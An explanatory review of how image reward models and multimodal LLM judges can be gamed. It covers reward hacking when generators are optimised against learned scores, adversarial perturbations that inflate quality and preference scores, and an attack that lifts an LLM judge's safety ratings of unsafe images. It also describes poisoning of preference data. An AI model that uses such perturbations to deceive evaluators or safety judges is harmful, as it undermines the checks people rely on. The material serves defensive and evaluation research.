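# Adversarial weaknesses of image reward models: why small high-frequency changes can raise a learned score, and which defences have been tried

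## What is an image reward model, and how can its score rise without the image improving?

An image reward model, or scorer for short, is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt used to generate it, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the image. Developers use these scores because human judgement is slow and expensive to collect. They compare image generators by their average scores, and they train or steer generators to produce images that score higher.

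In the second use, a generator can reach a higher score without making a better picture. Some of the changes that raise the score are easy to see, such as garish colour. Others are fine-grained noise that a viewer would hardly notice, similar to the small perturbations researchers have used since 2013 to make image classifiers mislabel images.

The generator is usually a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Flow models are closely related and also learn to turn noise into images. Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in many of the experiments, denoises latents, a compact numerical representation of the image, rather than pixels. A decoder network then turns the finished latents into pixels (*HERO*, 2024).

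### Learning a score from choices

The raw material is a large pile of human choices. An annotator sees a prompt and two images generated from it, and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such picks into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give it for images; with r for the score, it reads

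P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the scorer gives image A 1.5 and image B 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will pick A with probability 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's by much larger amounts. A pair that the scorer already ranks correctly by a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.02, so training on it barely changes the scorer.

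The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score has no natural zero, and a "high" score means only that the image ranks above others. Training also directly corrects the model's scores only for images that were shown to annotators.

### Four scorers and how well they agree with people

Each of the scorers in common use is a backbone, a network that already relates images to text, fine-tuned on human choices. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scorer of the same name, which fine-tunes the image-and-text network BLIP on 136,892 comparisons covering 8,878 prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which fine-tunes CLIP, a pair of encoders that places an image close to a text describing it. Its 583,747 training examples came from web app users who judged images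 for their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, which fine-tunes the same large version of CLIP using 798,090 choices by hired annotators.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a larger scorer, *HPSv3*, by replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that also takes images, and gathering 1.17 million comparisons that include good real photographs. It outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single number, to reduce the effect of annotators' mistakes.

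These scorers do well on the usual test, which measures how often they agree with human choices. ImageReward matched the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, and two annotators matched each other 65.3% of the time. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set, where two people agreed 78.1% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman because human experts scored 68.0%. Guessing scores 56.8% on that test, since the marking gives half a point for some ties. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because the experts were the authors' friends and colleagues and did not know what the original user had in mind.

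The accuracy also depends on whose images make up the test. Ma, Shui and colleagues ran the scorers on one another's test sets, with these results in per cent:

| Scorer | ImageReward's test set | PickScore's | HPSv2's | HPSv3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

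The last column uses images from newer generators and better photographs. The three older scorers do 14 to 18 points worse on it than on HPSv2's test set, though some of that drop may come from harder pairs. Ranking whole generators is easier than ranking single pairs, and HPSv3's ranking of generators correlates with people's at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.77 for ImageReward.

A scorer can predict which image people will prefer without parsing the picture very well. Su and colleagues held the image fixed and gave each scorer two captions, one right and one wrong. On WhatsUp, a test of where objects stand in relation to each other, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%, which is about chance, while HPSv3 scored 85.9%. Su and colleagues argue that the images in ordinary preference pairs differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a network can predict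 the human choice from appearance alone. They also say that preference training damaged HPSv3, which scores 16.6 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they treat as its base, on Winoground, a test of who does what to whom. However, HPSv3's developers name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B as the base, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two versions of Qwen.

In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of animation prompts, the weakest generator tested averaged 23.3 on HPSv2 and the strongest 28.2, so a one-point change is about a fifth of the gap between them.

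### Three ways to push a generator uphill

Methods for raising the score differ mainly in what they need from the scorer. The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) sorts reward fine-tuning methods by whether they use the scorer's gradient.

A scorer is differentiable, so one can compute the reward gradient, which is the direction in which each pixel, latent value or generator weight should change to raise the score fastest. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, a method that generates an image, scores it, traces the score's dependence back through the decoder and the denoising steps, and adjusts the generator's trainable weights to raise the score. Tracing back through all 50 denoising steps worked worse than tracing through only the last one or few, because gradients can explode over many steps. ReFL,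 an earlier method from Xu and colleagues, stops at a random late stage of denoising, predicts the finished image in one step, and scores that prediction. Noise optimisation leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient to adjust the random noise from which a single image starts. It needs no training, but it must be repeated for every prompt.

Reinforcement learning needs only the scores, not the scorer's gradient, so the reward can be anything a computer can measure. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision. Its algorithm, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. This takes a great many queries, and Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO. Reinforcement learning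 has nonetheless become a standard final stage in training image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer methods, including Flow-GRPO, which uses PickScore, and DanceGRPO, which uses a later release of HPSv2.

Search leaves the generator unchanged. Its simplest form, best-of-n, generates n images from different starting noises and keeps the one with the highest score; Xu and colleagues show the top image out of 64. Kirstain and colleagues, who also varied the wording of the prompt among the candidates, found that human raters preferred PickScore's selections to the generator's plain output 71.4% of the time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also tried an iterative version that starts from one noise, tests several neighbours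 at a fixed distance, moves to the best and repeats. This approximates the direction of the gradient using only scores.

### When the score and the picture part ways

The images often get better early in training. Clark and colleagues saw this with every method they compared on the aesthetic score, but the generators later collapsed into producing nearly the same high-scoring image over and over.

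Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) includes human judgement in its definition, in which scores increase but people judge the images worse or find unwanted patterns in them. The generator needs no intention to cheat, because optimisation pushes the score up even where the score is wrong.

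Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro to raise its HPS score. The score went up, along with a separate aesthetic score, but the colours became oversaturated and the images matched their prompts less well. The researchers also assembled 202 pairs of images in which one had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb, and the other did not. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, which in such a small sample is not clearly better than the 101 or so expected by chance. ImageReward did better, with 133 right and 7 ties.

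Search has the same problem, even though it changes no weights. Ma, Tong and colleagues used classifiers as scorers and found that, as the number of candidates grew, the selected images became less varied and drifted towards whatever the classifier scored highly. They call this "verifier hacking", where a verifier is a scorer.

Duplicated limbs and lurid skies are easy to see. Research on classifiers introduced the idea that a network's output can also change greatly when the image barely changes.

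### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label they had chosen. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. On AlexNet, a photo classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

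The direction of a change to an image evidently matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced small networks to 0% accuracy with adversarial distortions of about 0.06. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

They named these images adversarial examples. An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's output changes but a person's judgement would not. The largest change an attacker may make is called the perturbation budget. It is often a limit on the change to each pixel. For example, a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel change by at most four brightness steps.

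Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel, discard everything except its sign, and move each pixel by the full budget ε in that direction:

altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, this method changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. Thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push the output in the same direction. Replacing the error with a reward model's score in the same formula gives an image that should score higher and look the same.

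That recipe requires the network's gradients, and so in practice its weights, which makes it a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and can either query it many times to estimate which changes raise the score, or build the example against a different network and hope it also fools the target. The second option works better than one might expect, but unevenly. Szegedy and colleagues built examples against one small digit network and fed them to a larger one, which got 6.6% of them wrong, while Gaussian noise almost twice as large caused no errors. Between two simple linear classifiers, the error rate reached 87%.

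Methods for improving generators divide the same way. DRaFT and noise optimisation use the reward model's gradients, as a white-box attacker does, while reinforcement learning and best-of-n need only its scores, as a black-box attacker does. Unlike the attacks in the classifier experiments, none of these methods has to stay within a set distance of an original image. Still, *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) raises the concern that images found by search could serve as adversarial examples against the scorer, and proposes using them to train a more robust one.

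### Coarse and fine patterns

Much of this noise has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness varies rapidly from one place to the next. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has the highest frequency a digital image allows, because its brightness flips at every pixel. A bare wall lit by a window at one side is near the bottom of the range, because its brightness fades slowly and completes less than one full cycle across the entire image. A photograph contains the whole range. Its layout and broad shading are low-frequency, while hair, grain and crisp edges need high frequencies. If the checkerboard's light and dark squares differ by only a few brightness steps, most viewers will see plain grey.

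Black and colleagues trained an image generator using JPEG file size as the reward, with no model of human taste. When they rewarded large files, the generator learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly. When they rewarded small files, it dropped the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. A generator can learn to make fine noise whenever that raises its reward, but this doesn't explain why noise would ever raise the score from a model trained on human choices.

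### The puzzle

HPSv2 predicts people's choices on its test images slightly better than one person predicts another's, but optimising against its score can still produce pictures that people dislike. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with a similar weakness to a Potemkin village, because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail on other inputs.

A score can rise without the image improving partly because test accuracy is an average over images that generators happened to produce, while an optimiser looks for images with high scores. Suppose a scorer wildly overrates one image in a thousand. In a test on pairs of images, this would lower its accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 64 images has a 6% chance of having such an image in the batch, and with 1,000 images the chance is 63%. Following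 the gradient doesn't rely on chance, since each step moves the image towards a higher score whether or not the score is right. So a scorer can agree well with people on ordinary images and still be wrong about those selected for their high scores.

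## How far can a barely visible change move an image score?

The most direct way to find such errors is to build adversarial examples against a scorer and measure how far its score moves. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with no-reference quality metrics, which rate an image's technical quality (blur, noise, compression damage) without comparing it to an undistorted original. Most of these metrics are neural networks fitted to human ratings, which makes them similar to image reward models, but they take no prompt and their ratings concern damage more than aesthetic preference.

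The scorers that developers use to train image generators have had much less of this testing. I found no test of ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2 that set a fixed limit on the size of the change, so most of the evidence comes from related models.

### Changes that viewers could not see

Invisibility matters more for a quality metric than for a classifier. If an attacker adds visible grain to a photograph of a dog, a classifier should still label it a dog, but a quality metric can correctly lower its score because the grain has damaged the picture. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem using BRISQUE, a metric based on hand-designed statistics of natural images. A gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 per pixel covered a photograph in visible speckle, though it left the subject intact.

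So they let people decide which changes were small enough. Their attack searched for the altered image that made this quantity as large as possible:

λ · (metric's score for the altered image − human rating of the original)² − distance between the two images

The squared term is large when the metric's score is badly wrong, and the distance term keeps the altered image close to the original. A larger λ produces a bigger error but a more visible change. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with 32 values of λ for each image, producing versions that ranged from nearly identical to clearly damaged.

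Fifteen observers then looked at each version and its original, for one second each, and reported whether the two differed. A version passed if the observers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. The researchers kept the passing version that had moved the score most. They repeated this for 12 photographs, four metrics and four formulas for the distance, which produced 192 altered images. Nearly all the pixel changes in them were smaller than 4/255.

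Before the attack, each metric's ranking of the images had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On a set that mixed the 12 originals with their 12 altered versions, the correlation fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. UNIQUE, the deepest neural network of the four, did worst, and its score typically moved by more than 60% of the largest shift its scale allowed. The weakness isn't confined to deep networks, since the correlation for BRISQUE, whose features come from hand-designed statistics, also fell to between 0.10 and 0.20.

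The sample was only twelve photographs, and people might notice more if they had longer than one second and could flick back and forth between the two images. The attack could also push scores in either direction, whereas a generator trained on a score exploits only the upward errors. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones, which disrupts the ranking. Still, this is the only experiment of its kind here in which people checked that the changes were invisible, and the metrics lost nearly all their agreement with human judgement.

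Zhang and colleagues also tried dropping the distance term and maximising each metric alone. For all four metrics, this produced images with obvious distortions and higher scores. They conclude that withstanding the invisible attack is the easier task, and that a metric must do so before anyone can rely on it to guide image restoration.

### Fifteen metrics, nine attacks

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, tested many more metrics and looked only at attacks meant to raise the score. Video engineers already face a version of this problem, because some encoders have a setting that tunes compressed video to score well on VMAF, a learned quality measure, and the tuning can make the video look worse.

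Six of the nine attacks compute a separate change for each image from the metric's gradient. The simplest is FGSM, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. I-FGSM takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The other three attacks produce a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that raises the scores of most images when added to them.

To make the metrics comparable, Antsiferova and colleagues rescaled each one so that the scores of unaltered images ran from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.25 therefore means that the attack raised the score by a quarter of that range. Altered images can score above 1. The table gives eight of the 15 metrics. Its last column is a statistical distance between the scores before and after I-FGSM, and higher values mean a larger upward shift.

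| Metric | Description | Mean gain over nine attacks | Shift under I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | vision transformer | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | predicts technical and aesthetic ratings | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | first learns to rank distorted images | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| CLIP-IQA | compares the image with text prompts in CLIP | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| MDTVSFA | video metric trained on several datasets | 0.28 | 1.01 |
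| KonCept512 | convolutional network | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| VSFA | earlier video metric | 0.90 | 2.05 |
| FPR | reconstructs features of a missing original | 2.59 | 3.34 |

KonCept512 is the median metric, so a typical gain was about a third of the ordinary range. FPR's average gain was more than two and a half times that range.

Antsiferova and colleagues list MANIQA, NIMA and RankIQA among the safer metrics. The case for MANIQA is weaker than its place at the top suggests, because the universal patterns tended to lower its scores, and those failed attacks pull down its average. Against I-FGSM, which fits the change to each image, MANIQA came 12th out of 15. Optimising an image by following a scorer's gradient is much closer to I-FGSM than to adding a fixed pattern, so the last column is probably the better guide for reward hacking. CLIP-IQA does best there, though I-FGSM raised the scores of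 every metric in the comparison.

CLIP-IQA and NIMA are the metrics that most resemble preference scorers. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, as PickScore and HPSv2 do, but without their training on human preferences. NIMA was trained on people's ratings of how attractive photographs are. Both were more robust than most of the metrics, but their scores still rose by an average of roughly a fifth of the ordinary range.

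Nobody looked at these images to check that the changes were invisible. The gradient methods based on FGSM limit the change to each pixel, but Antsiferova and colleagues estimated visible damage with formulas such as SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives 1 when they are identical. Every metric became easier to fool as the permitted damage grew. The gains therefore show which metrics are more fragile, but not how much of the rise came from changes a viewer would have missed. The metrics that are harder to fool tend to crop or shrink the image before scoring it, which is relevant to the defences that people have tried.

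### Attacking a metric from outside

All these attacks are white-box. Researchers often check an optimised image with a second metric that was not used in the optimisation, to detect changes that work only on the first.

Zhang and colleagues' results support that check. When they scored the images built for each metric with the other three, the correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.85 in 37 of the 48 combinations and never fell below 0.61. The four metrics had different weaknesses, and the changes appeared in different parts of the image. Those built for BRISQUE lay mainly in smooth and textured regions, while those for CORNIA, which compares image patches with a learned codebook, followed edges and strong textures.

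Later work shows that a better-designed attack transfers better to metrics the attacker can't inspect. Black-box attacks that query the metric need nearly 10,000 queries for one image. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the hidden metric's gradient from other metrics that the attacker can inspect. Liu, Li and colleagues reason that metrics trained for the same task should share the broad shape of their gradients but differ in the fine fluctuations, so averaging should cancel the fluctuations and leave the shared part. SEGA averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image and over three accessible metrics. It then changes each pixel by a fixed amount, except where the averaged gradient is weak or a model of human vision predicts that the change would be visible.

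At a strength of 0.03, just under 8/255, SEGA moved the scores of four hidden metrics by an average of 10 to 18 points out of 100 on one set of photographs and 5 to 22 points on another. When Liu and colleagues transferred Zhang and colleagues' attack in the same way, it moved the scores by 2.5 to 8 points, even with the best source metric. The figures count movement in both directions, because SEGA raises scores below 50 and lowers the rest.

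SEGA was not always the strongest attack. Against LIQE, a metric built on CLIP, ordinary one-step FGSM moved scores on the second set by 24.9 points, while SEGA moved them by 22.1. But FGSM did more visible damage, with an SSIM of 0.74 against SEGA's 0.84. Even 0.84 is some way below the 1.0 of an identical image, and Liu and colleagues checked visibility with formulas and sample pictures, not with a panel of viewers.

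The result for LIQE is the most relevant to preference scorers. SEGA took its gradients from three convolutional networks, and although LIQE is a transformer, its scores still moved by 15 points on the first set and 22 on the second. The order of the images changed less than the scores, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.81 between the rankings before and after. So a second scorer gives some protection, but it can share part of the first one's error.

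### Language models as judges

Developers also score generated images by showing them to a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, and asking it questions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, June 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 750 images generated by DALL-E 3, each with its prompt.

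The researchers tried six procedures for turning text from this kind of judge into a number. VQAScore is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. TIFA and DSG split the prompt into many small questions about objects, attributes and relations, and combine the answers. The other three prompt the model for a rating directly.

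Wang and colleagues compared three families of change. Degradations are blur or random noise. Hand-made changes include black padding, boxes drawn around objects, and the words of the prompt laid faintly over the picture. Learned changes are found by optimising the pixels within a budget of 8/255. Most of the learned attacks adapt methods for making a model misdescribe an image, and the researchers added their own, MGSIA. The table gives the lowest and highest change in the average score across the six procedures, on a scale of 100.

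| Change to the image | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.5 to 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.8 |
| Blur | −1.9 to +0.1 | −12.0 to −1.3 |
| Padding and boxes | −0.4 to +1.6 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| Prompt laid over the picture | 0.0 to +7.9 | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| AttackVLM and Chain of Attack (learned) | −1.6 to +1.1 | −1.0 to +0.9 |
| Target Text Embedding (learned) | 0.0 to +16.8 | +2.0 to +11.3 |
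| MGSIA (learned) | +0.7 to +35.6 | +8.7 to +14.3 |

Random noise had almost no effect, while an optimised change moved some scores by more than 10 points. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. AttackVLM and Chain of Attack also optimise their changes, but they did no better than drawing boxes on the picture, because they steer the image towards a target that has little to do with how the judge produces its score.

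MGSIA targets what the procedures have in common. It turns the prompt into small yes-or-no questions and adjusts the pixels to make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to each. It also moves the model's internal representation of the image towards the average for high-scoring images. Optimising for a top rating, such as the text "100.0", lowered LLaVA's VQAScore by 1.6 points, while the yes-or-no part of MGSIA alone raised it by 36.5 points.

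The largest gain in the table was 35.6, when LLaVA's average VQAScore rose from 63.0 to 98.6. The smallest was 0.7, from 89.2 to 89.9, for a procedure that asks LLaVA for a rating. That score started near the top of the scale, so the small gain may be due as much to limited room to rise as to robustness.

The same attack worked on judgements of safety. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL for a short safety rating of each of 750 unsafe images, with higher numbers meaning safer. The attack raised the average rating from 27.9 to 83.3.

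The effect carried over to larger models of the same family, but less strongly. Images altered to score higher with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained between 3.6 and 11.4 points when the 32-billion-parameter version rated them. On GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2025, the gains were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points for the three rating procedures. Wang and colleagues describe this as successfully deceiving a commercial model, but that claim is much too strong, since random noise alone had raised one of Qwen's ratings by 0.8 points.

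The study also relied on its budget of 8/255 to keep the changes inconspicuous. That isn't a safe assumption, because Zhang and colleagues' speckled photograph had the same budget. The experiment shows that a limited change can greatly inflate a judge's score, but not that the change would go unnoticed.

### What is known about preference scorers

The closest to a direct test is one of CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits a text by comparing their representations in CLIP. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions, not on human preferences. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) tested CLIPScore as a judge of image editing, where a high score should mean that the edited picture matches the instruction. They allowed changes of at most 2/255, half the level that Zhang and colleagues' viewers generally missed. Changes this small could make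 unedited pictures, and even pure noise, score higher than genuine edits.

*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised CLIPScore by an average of 43% with images optimised to match the titles of ten famous artworks at once, and by 27% with images optimised for sets of ImageNet classes. The method keeps brightness values within a valid range but doesn't limit how far the image can move from the starting picture. The results therefore show how high the score can go for an image that doesn't deserve it, but they don't measure how far an invisible change can move the score.

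For the preference scorers themselves, there is one measurement of local sensitivity. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define the sharpness of a scorer r as

average over images x of [ r(x) − lowest score within distance ρ of x ]

A scorer is sharp if a small change can lower its score a lot. Taking one step of length ρ against the reward gradient gives an estimate of the lowest score such a change can produce. For a small enough step, moving along the gradient raises the score by about as much as moving against it lowers it, so sharpness also indicates how much an attacker could gain.

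Kim and Sim tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 around generated images while training Stable Diffusion on it with a version of DRaFT. They used PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. The sharper HPSv2 was around the images, the lower they scored on the other two models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the idea that training moves the generator into regions where small changes sway the score. But the measurements come from successive points in training, and any two quantities that drift during training will correlate. The correlations also don't show how many points HPSv2 would gain within a budget of, say, 4/255.

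Wang and colleagues attacked one model trained on human preferences, LLaVA-Reward, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL. In their experiment, it scored images for safety rather than appeal. Altering the images using the ordinary Qwen model raised the average score from 34.8 to 61.7, while adding random noise raised it to 36.7. Preference training had not removed the weakness LLaVA-Reward shared with Qwen.

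A scorer can also become biased during training. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *The Alignment Illusion* that slightly altered images in the preference data, which look harmless and fit their prompts, can make a scorer favour a concept an attacker has chosen. A generator trained on that scorer then picks up the same bias.

These experiments don't give a figure for ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. No bounded test has turned up for the LAION aesthetic predictor either, though one may exist. This predictor is a small network that rates an image's appeal from its CLIP representation. The indirect evidence that small changes can move a score is stronger for some scorers than for others. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor all use CLIP, and small changes moved the scores of other CLIP-based models (CLIP-IQA, LIQE and CLIPScore). HPSv3 uses an earlier version of the Qwen model that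 LLaVA-Reward is built on. ImageReward uses BLIP, which none of the scorers in these experiments use, so the only reason to expect ImageReward to be equally easy to fool is that the weakness is common among image networks in general.

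## Does ordinary optimisation find these weaknesses without an attacker?

Ordinary optimisation sometimes finds these weaknesses. Image generators optimised for higher scores have produced fine-grained noise or excess texture, even though nobody was trying to fool the scorer. The outcome depends on both the scorer and the optimisation method, and other runs produced more obvious faults, such as oversaturated colours or repeated objects. These methods don't limit how far the image may change, so the results can't show how much a score rises while the picture looks the same.

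### Training on the reward gradient

Training a generator directly on a scorer's gradient dates from 2023, when DRaFT and a similar method called AlignProp appeared. Both search for the generator weights θ that give the highest average score. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, write their shared objective as

maximise over θ: average of r(M_θ(z)) over random noise z

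where z is the noise an image starts from, M_θ is the whole denoising process that turns it into an image, and r is the scorer.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, added a reward to a different kind of training, distillation. They trained a fast "student" generator that makes an image in two to four denoising steps, while its teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1, takes 50. In training, they add noise to a real image and use the teacher to remove a little of it. The student predicts the finished image from the noisier version, and a slowly updated copy of the student predicts it from the cleaner one. The predictions should agree because both versions lie on the path to the same image. The distillation loss, L_LCD, is the distance between the two predictions.

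Students trained this way are fast, but their images are worse than the teacher's. Li and colleagues tried to make up the difference with a score:

L = L_LCD − β · (average score of the student's one-step predictions)

A larger β gives the score more weight. The student predicts a finished image in one step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a long chain of denoising steps as it does in DRaFT. Li and colleagues trained separate students on CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2.

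The student trained on ImageReward produced images full of high-frequency noise, even though the distillation loss was still pulling its predictions towards the teacher's.

The table compares the students using four steps. The HPSv2.1 column averages results across four prompt styles. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values mean a closer match. The last three rows use a proxy scorer, described below.

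| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 25.1 | 12.66 |
| Student, no reward | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| Student, CLIPScore | 27.5 | 19.22 |
| Student, PickScore | 29.1 | 22.02 |
| Student, ImageReward | 31.7 | 42.69 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| Student, PickScore through proxy | 24.0 | 16.27 |
| Student, ImageReward through proxy | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| Student, HPSv2.1 through proxy | 28.2 | 17.52 |

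HPSv2.1 was not used to train the ImageReward student, yet it scored the student's noisy images well above the teacher's images. Anyone using HPSv2.1 to check for reward hacking would have concluded that the training had gone well. The problem did show up in FID, which worsened from 32.12 with two denoising steps to 42.69 with four. Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 failed to penalise the noise because it shrinks every image before scoring it.

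Li and colleagues also hired people to compare images from two of the students, one trained on CLIPScore and the other on HPSv2.1. With four steps, people preferred the CLIPScore student's images to the teacher's 59.4% of the time, and the HPSv2.1 student's 57.1% of the time. Against the student trained without a reward, the figures were 81.7% and 69.0%. Both rewards therefore improved the images. But people preferred the HPSv2.1 student less often in both comparisons, even though it scored 6.5 points higher on HPSv2.1 than the CLIPScore student. The raters didn't judge the ImageReward student, so the evidence for noise in its images comes from samples and FID.

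### The noise did not appear with every scorer

Li and colleagues repeated the training with an extremely large β to test whether stronger optimisation against the other three scorers would also produce noise. It did not, but it caused other flaws. HPSv2.1 led to strong colours and repeated objects from the prompt, PickScore led to muted colours, and CLIPScore led to pictures with the words of the prompt written into them.

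The words the generator wrote resemble the prompt text that Wang and colleagues laid over pictures to raise LLaVA's scores, but the generator learned to write them through training alone.

All four scorers shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, so shrinking can't fully explain why only training with ImageReward produced noise. The explanation for HPSv2.1's high scores is also incomplete, because if shrinking erased the noise completely, ImageReward's score wouldn't depend on it either, and its gradient wouldn't push the student to add it. Either some trace of the noise survives and raises ImageReward's score, or the noise is a side effect of training that the score doesn't penalise. The experiment doesn't show which.

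The attack experiments offered the least evidence about ImageReward, but under ordinary optimisation it looks at least as vulnerable as the scorers built on CLIP. However, Li and colleagues judged by eye whether noise was present, and they used only one training set-up. A different generator or learning rate might have given a different result.

### A proxy scorer that takes latents

To remedy this, Li and colleagues placed a second network between the student and the scorer. This proxy takes latents and a prompt and returns a score, so it never handles pixels. It uses CLIP's text encoder, but they trained its image encoder from scratch to match latents with captions, much as CLIP's developers had trained theirs on pixels.

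The proxy then learns to imitate the original scorer while the student is training. Each round of distillation supplies latents for the real training image, the student's prediction, and the prediction from a slowly updated copy of the student. The original scorer rates all three after the decoder turns them into pixels, while the proxy rates the latents directly. For each pair, a formula like Bradley–Terry turns each scorer's two scores into a probability of preferring one image to the other. Training moves the proxy's probabilities closer to the original scorer's.

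The student follows only the proxy's gradient. ImageReward still influences the result, but the student never receives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise ImageReward's score, so the original scorer doesn't have to be differentiable.

With the proxy in place, the high-frequency noise disappeared from the sample images. The ImageReward student's FID fell from 42.69 to 17.20, better than the 19.05 of the student trained with no reward. Its HPSv2.1 score also fell, from 31.7 to 26.9, but stayed above the teacher's. Across the three scorers, the students trained through a proxy kept 43% to 58% of the HPSv2.1 gain from direct training.

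Some of the lost gain was probably undeserved, since HPSv2.1 had rated noisy images so highly. But the proxy may also have helped simply by weakening the optimisation. A direct comparison would need a student trained on ImageReward itself and stopped at the same score, which the table doesn't include. The human comparisons covered only students trained without the proxy, so they don't show whether people would prefer the cleaner images.

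### Adjusting the noise behind a single image

Noise optimisation, which adjusts the noise instead of the generator's weights, has this objective:

maximise over z: r(M(z))

In each round, the optimiser traces the gradient back through the denoising steps to z and changes z slightly. Tang and colleagues use a sampler that adds fresh random noise at each of 50 steps, and they optimise all of that noise as well as the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the optimiser adjusts roughly 800,000 numbers per picture. Tang and colleagues prove that, if the score varies smoothly with the noise, a small enough step never lowers the average score.

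The proof guarantees a higher score but not necessarily a better picture. Random noise with this many values has very regular statistics, such as a mean close to 0 and a variance close to 1, and the generator learned to denoise only such noise. The objective doesn't require z to keep these statistics. Tang and colleagues show that z can drift into regions that random sampling would almost never reach, where the generator makes large errors.

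One experiment used a small model that generates points on a ring, with a reward that was highest at a location outside the ring. After 1,000 steps, every point had left the ring. A second experiment gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and rewarded the average brightness of the image. After 50 steps, the duck was white.

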